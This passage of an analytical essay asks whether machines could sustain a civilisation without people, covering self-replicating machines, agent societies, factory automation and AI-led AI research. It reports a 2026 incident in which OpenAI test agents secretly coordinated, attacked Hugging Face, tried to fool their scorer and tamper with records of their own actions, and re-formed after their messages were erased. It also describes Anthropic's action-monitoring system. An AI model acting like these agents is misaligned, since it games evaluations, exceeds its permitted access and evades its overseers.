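Even if he is right, a robot civilisation might not need goals of its own. His main concern is whether a machine's symbols and goals can mean anything to the machine itself, but a system only has to carry on to pass the removal test. An open-ended borrowed goal could be enough for that, though the machines couldn't replace it if circumstances made it useless.

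### Preventing machines from evolving

For machines to keep a borrowed goal, their designers would have to stop selection from changing it. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, proposes several safeguards for self-copying machines on the Moon. Ellery's group has nearly finished developing a 3D-printed electric motor for these machines, but hasn't yet managed to print the vacuum tubes that would replace chips.

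The main safeguard against evolution is error correction. Each machine would inherit its instructions with extra symbols that reveal mistakes, as spacecraft messages to Earth do. Machines could also carry several copies of the most important instructions and compare them. Ellery and Eiben note that the resources needed for correction rise only gradually as errors become far rarer. They would also fix the machines' control circuits before use so that the machines couldn't learn, although each circuit needs some adjustment because of small differences in manufacture.

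They say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion, and suggest aiming for one in a million billion. At the routine rate, a copy of the NASA factory's 272 billion bits would contain about 270 errors. At the stricter rate, only about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error. But Ellery and Eiben imagine about two million machines, so around 540 of them would have a flaw in their inherited instructions. Most flaws would be harmless or would stop the machine from working, but a single flaw that helps a machine to reproduce would be enough for selection to act on.

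Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that their safeguards might only slow evolution, and warn that partial control can create an illusion of control. They therefore also make the machines depend on supplies that can be cut off. The machines would need sodium and chlorine from Earth, and metals such as tungsten and cobalt from a central store on the Moon, and could not copy themselves if either supply stopped. Ellery and Eiben also considered building all the machines in a central factory, but rejected this because it would lose most of the benefit of self-replication.

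These supplies would make the machines dependent on imports, as the controllers did for the miners and fabricators, but here designers would create the dependence on purpose. Even if vacuum tubes replaced imported chips, the machines would still need imported salt. As long as the salt came from people, the population would fail the removal test.

### Whether groups acquire aims

Perhaps a group could develop aims that none of its members had. *Project Sid* (2024), by the AI company Altera, simulated societies of 10 to more than 1,000 language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took on specialised roles such as farmer, miner and guard, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on cultural ideas and a religion. Altera calls these results preliminary, but also milestones towards AI civilisations.

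Much of this came from the prompts and the game. Altera had told the agents in its village to survive together and make the village efficient. It also wrote their first tax law and the procedure for changing it, and made some agents priests of an existing parody religion. Minecraft has crops to grow and ore to dig, and language models are trained on a lot of text about farmers, elections and priests. The agents did divide the jobs among themselves, which is part of running a society. But their shared aim came from Altera, so the simulation doesn't show that joining agents together creates aims.

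Masumori and Ikegami's agents had no shared aim in their prompts. In a world with two energy-rich areas, they gathered around both, and those in the same area sometimes moved in step. The location of the energy explains the gathering, and moving together isn't necessarily a sign of common purpose. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini mostly stayed put once they had enough energy and had reached the population limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring even when they had enough energy.

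### Lasting, reproducing and inventing

The agents that stayed put survived well and had reproduced as far as the rules allowed, but they had stopped looking for anything new. Other systems can also have some of these abilities but not others. Some definitions of life, according to Rennard, require an organism to maintain itself, while others require a population that reproduces and evolves. A mule maintains itself but usually can't reproduce. Tierra's programs reproduced and evolved, but did nothing to maintain the computer they depended on. Ellery and Eiben's machines would maintain and copy themselves, but their designers would try to prevent them from becoming anything new.

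Endless invention may be the hardest of these abilities. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, list open-ended evolution among the field's greatest unsolved challenges. They suggest it may be difficult because formal systems can't change their own axioms. If so, no ordinary program could keep inventing for ever by itself. This is speculative, and robots might partly avoid the problem because they would keep meeting new situations in the physical world.

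An assigned goal can also hinder invention. Cisneros argues that the path to a complex result often includes steps that seem to lead away from it, so a system that only takes steps that seem to bring it closer to a fixed goal may miss it. For example, machines whose only goal was full warehouses might never develop their own electronics if every early version worked worse than the imported controllers they already had.

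A population of machines could divide up its goals as well as its work. Most machines could keep the warehouses full, while a few had the open-ended goal of learning whatever they could. An overseer or a fixed rule would then have to determine how much steel goes to experiments while the warehouses still have room.

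## Factories and AI agents in use today

Some factories make robots with almost no one present, and AI agents have divided up work among themselves and now help to design their successors. Each of the four functions of a robot civilisation therefore has some counterpart in use today, but no single system performs all of them, and no population of machines yet decides for itself how much steel to use for experiments.

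### Robots that make robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the main count of factory robots. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, the number in operation rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China. The 9% rise equals about 420,000 robots, so around 180,000 of the new ones must have replaced robots that went out of use. IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

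These figures are totals for all robots and don't show how many work without people. A typical industrial robot is an arm that engineers could reprogram for many tasks, but most factories bolt it to the floor and use it to weld or lift the same kind of part for years.

Humanoid robots are still rare. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian news report, gives IFR's first count of them. About 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, or roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed. Buyers wanted many of them to produce training data rather than do a job, and carmakers testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten. Bank of America expects deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. But for now, manufacturers' spending fits Drexler's and Lee's view that simpler machines are the better buy for factory work.

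The best-known case of robots making robots is a plant run by FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer. Null and Caulfield reported in *Fade to Black* (2003) that its robots were building about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. At that rate, a 30-day run would produce 1,500 robots. The machines at the metal parts company could run without help for far less time, six hours or so.

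A factory that runs unattended for 30 days might not last that long if it were cut off from the outside world. Its electricity comes from a grid that people operate, and its robots use materials and components made by other companies. People also design the robots, set up the production line and repair it between runs. FANUC has automated much of the daily work, but people still do the tasks that are needed every few weeks or years.

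Other "dark" factories, so called because machines don't need light, divide the work in much the same way. *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012) describes a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers around the clock. The plant still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. Xiaomi also promotes its Beijing phone plant as a dark factory, but phone factories assemble chips, screens and batteries made elsewhere.

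Some makers of humanoids want their robots to help build more of them. Agility Robotics said in 2023 that its robots would carry containers of parts around its factory in Oregon. In 2025, Figure announced a plant that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, with its own robots doing some of the assembly and carrying. Apptronik announced a similar plan that year with Jabil, a contract manufacturer. These are the companies' descriptions of their own plans. A robot that carries motors to an assembly station helps build another robot, but someone else has to make the motors.

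### Where a humanoid's parts come from

Tesla presented a prototype of its Optimus robot in 2022. It had 28 actuators, the motorised joints and pistons that move its body, and a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery.

Each actuator combines a motor with gears or a screw. Computer-controlled machines cut the metal and wind the motor's copper coils. People still set up those machines, change worn tools and investigate when a batch comes out slightly wrong. Machines could do more of this, since most of it is the kind of work FANUC has already automated.

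The motors need strong magnets, which usually contain neodymium. To make them, a plant separates neodymium from chemically very similar elements, turns it into an alloy, grinds the alloy into powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field and bakes it. Pumps and furnaces do the physical work, while people run the process and maintain the plant. China makes roughly nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for some of them, and Elon Musk told investors that this had affected the production of Optimus. The magnets and the machines to install them already existed, but the magnets couldn't be shipped until an official approved the export.

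A battery of this size holds about 130 cylindrical cells, if each stores 17 or 18 watt-hours. Cell factories are highly automated but hard to get working. The Swedish company Northvolt raised billions of dollars and bought modern equipment, yet it produced only a small fraction of the cells it had planned and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its failure had several causes, but it supports Lee's claim that owning the machines doesn't mean knowing how to run them.

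Chips are the hardest part to make without people, even though a modern chip plant looks more like a robot civilisation than almost any other factory. Vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines, and few people work on the factory floor. Most of the human work happens elsewhere. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. The most advanced plants also depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, can make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers, and ASML's engineers help keep it running.

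So the factories that make these products all employ people, and the number of people involved grows as one traces the parts back to their origins. Final assembly gets most of the publicity, but it might be one of the easier stages to automate.

The supply of chips and electricity also limits how fast robots could multiply. A new chip plant usually takes two years or more to build, and the equipment that connects new factories and data centres to the grid is scarce. The International Energy Agency reported in *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) that buyers were waiting up to four years for large power transformers. Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first. If chips or transformers took longer than that, they would slow the robots' growth, as the imported controllers did with the miners and fabricators.

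### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, AI agents formed an organisation without being asked to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning for the report.

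Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the exercise requires. These agents began looking for a general way to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about that program.

One agent became the main organiser. The agent that had set up the message board passed on its notes to this newer agent, which had the same exercise but a much larger computing budget. The newer agent assigned others to several lines of research. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to it. The organiser closely resembles the overseer that Ngo predicted, except that no designer created the role.

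Other agents specialised too, some as recruiters who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help everyone else. The agents also developed rules about who owned a shared file and who could veto a change. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a backup but hesitated, because only the owner was meant to change the file. It checked how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

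The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started signing their messages cryptographically.

The group was also bad at questioning its own beliefs. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers that the exercises required. But they thought the scorer would check how they had found them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it or to tamper with the records of their own actions. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks just by submitting the answers. Hundreds of agents were dividing up unnecessary work. A robot civilisation could make the same kind of mistake and build a mine or a power station it didn't need, and allocating the work efficiently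 would only help it waste more material.

Nobody planned this organisation, but a researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same experimental model, which may explain why they could understand one another's very short messages. The incident is good evidence that copies of a general-purpose model can share out work without a manager appointed by people. It is much weaker evidence about specialised machines, because a machine built for one job, such as a furnace, can't switch to another, such as recruiting.

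The attack is also evidence about where AI agents' goals come from. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined in its busiest hour. By this classification, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 66 wanted resources or access more broadly that the group could share, and 21 wanted to help the others. METR didn't check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, a large majority were gathering resources much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although each had started with a task that had a clear end. But agents that sacrificed their own chances for the group don't fit the prediction that a machine will protect itself.

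The organisation collapsed quickly. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably stopped them. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and by the end of the next day the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot.

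### How much of Moltbook was people

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, has far more agents, but the evidence that they organised themselves is much weaker. Within days of the site's opening in January 2026, agents there had apparently founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users in the loop.

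That description is true only in that programs do the posting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which makes the agent "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time. Reporters also found that people could post as any agent.

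Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people intervened. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person has stepped in. Li scored irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent that posts three times within 12 minutes and then waits nearly 12 hours to post again scores about 1.4.

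Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were in between. None of the six most widely reported episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four closely synchronised accounts produced about a third of all the comments.

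A regular schedule shows only that a timer is running, and someone may still have told the agent exactly what to post. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. This rate is strong evidence of automation but does not show who chose the subject. Irregular posting might also have technical causes. Li found no link between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its content, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

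The agents had little back-and-forth conversation. Almost 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely engaged with those who had engaged with them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents changed their behaviour overnight when the site's firm rules changed, but largely ignored softer guidance. It concludes that Moltbook has the structure of a society without much of the social function. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network as a whole resembles human ones, with short chains linking most members, but casts doubt on whether the agents had anything like sustained exchanges.

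The difference from the ExploitGym agents may come from the groups' tasks. The agents in OpenAI's test shared a difficult problem, and one agent's discovery could save the others days of work, whereas nothing on Moltbook depended on getting a reply.

A security breach also put Moltbook through a small removal test. The site went offline for 44 hours, and when it returned, agents couldn't log in until their owners reconnected them. The agents that came back first were mostly those Li had classified as human-influenced. About three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous before the shutdown never reappeared in Li's data.

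### Machines that help to design machines

The third function, keeping and improving designs, has advanced furthest in AI research. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports that the company used a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either did large pieces under close direction or worked more independently.

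None of the work reached the top level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would identify a problem, choose a response, and develop, test and introduce a solution without human involvement. Anthropic based its figures on internal records such as workplace messages, and used its own models to do the rating. It also has a commercial interest in the result, though it published the figures as part of a warning. The jump since February is so large that it is probably real, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

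About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and their supervision is largely automatic. A monitoring program checks every action before it happens. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, which works out to more than 20,000. Another program flags about 100,000 records a week for further review, and people see around 50 of them. Without people, most of this checking would continue, but nobody would deal with the most serious cases.

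People also limit how fast the work can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck because Claude writes so much of the code. The 50 hours of human labour limited how quickly machines could copy themselves in the same way. Anthropic could remove the bottleneck by letting Claude approve its own code, but then nobody would be checking how Claude's successors were changing.

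The remaining human work may be harder to automate than the work machines have taken over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which models rerun the code from a published paper and try to get the same results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But original research also requires choosing the questions and judging the answers, which people at Anthropic still do.

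*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of outside experts and AI researchers, notes that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Even full automation of AI research would cover only part of this function. A robot civilisation would also have to redesign its pumps, magnets and chip plants, and it would have to build a new pump to find out whether it works.

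### Whether people can still stop them

People set the aims of all these systems. FANUC's robots build more robots because customers order robots, and Anthropic's agents work on problems the company chose. People can also still switch the systems off, as OpenAI did several times in 2026.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and told METR that it had blocked access to the model even for its own researchers. OpenAI also paused some of its training, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

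No model prevented either step. OpenAI could stop the models by ending the programs because it controlled the computers they ran on. This is strong evidence that people still have final control over such systems, at least when one company runs them and is willing to lose time and money.

Stopping a system in time is harder, because someone first has to notice the problem. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI worked out a week later that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had stopped similar behaviour once already. METR reports that agents were leaving one another messages in June. When their activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI paused some of its tests and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next evening the new agents were communicating too.

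So erasing the messages removed the organisation but not the model's tendency to form one. Similarly, if robots' control programs made them organise in ways that nobody wanted, their owners could shut down every robot in a factory and still get the same behaviour from the next batch, unless they changed the programs.

### If everyone left

If all people stopped taking part tomorrow, the handling of surprises would start to fail first, within minutes. Somewhere, a part would jam or a sensor would give a false reading, and a machine would stop and wait for a technician. Each fault would stop only one line at first, but the stoppages would spread because the lines supply one another. Most AI agents would also finish their assigned tasks or use up their budgets within hours or days, and no one would give them more.

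Electricity would probably fail next. Automatic controls keep a grid stable from second to second, but people arrange its fuel, schedule its power stations and restart it after a failure. On 28 April 2025, almost all of Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Engineers restored most of it by the next morning, and without them it would have stayed off. A large grid might keep running without people for hours or perhaps weeks, depending on the weather and luck. Data centres have backup generators, but typically only enough fuel for a day or two.

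| Time after people leave | What would probably stop | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | Many production lines; most work by AI agents | Nobody clears faults or sets new tasks |
| Hours to weeks | Most of the power grid, then the data centres | Nobody supplies fuel or restarts the grid |
| Up to about a month | The best unattended factories, if they still had power | Materials run out and faults build up |
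| Years | Isolated machines with their own solar panels | Batteries, bearings and electronics wear out |

These are rough estimates, since nobody has run the experiment. They suggest that the lack of new chips, the biggest obstacle to growth, wouldn't be the first thing to stop the machines, because existing chips last for years.

Even if the power and cooling kept working, the processors would gradually fail. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 processors. The training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and staff had to intervene in a major way only three times. But software can't repair a broken processor, only work around it. Around 220 interruptions involved faulty processors or their memory. If every such fault were permanent, about 9% of the working processors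 would fail each year, and half would be gone in seven or eight years.

Factory robots would wear out too. IFR's figures imply that about 4% of them go out of use each year, even with people maintaining them. If a factory had a machine that could do repairs, it could use parts from broken robots to fix others, but eventually they would all stop working.

A weather station with its own solar panels might outlast all the factories, but it couldn't make a new battery.
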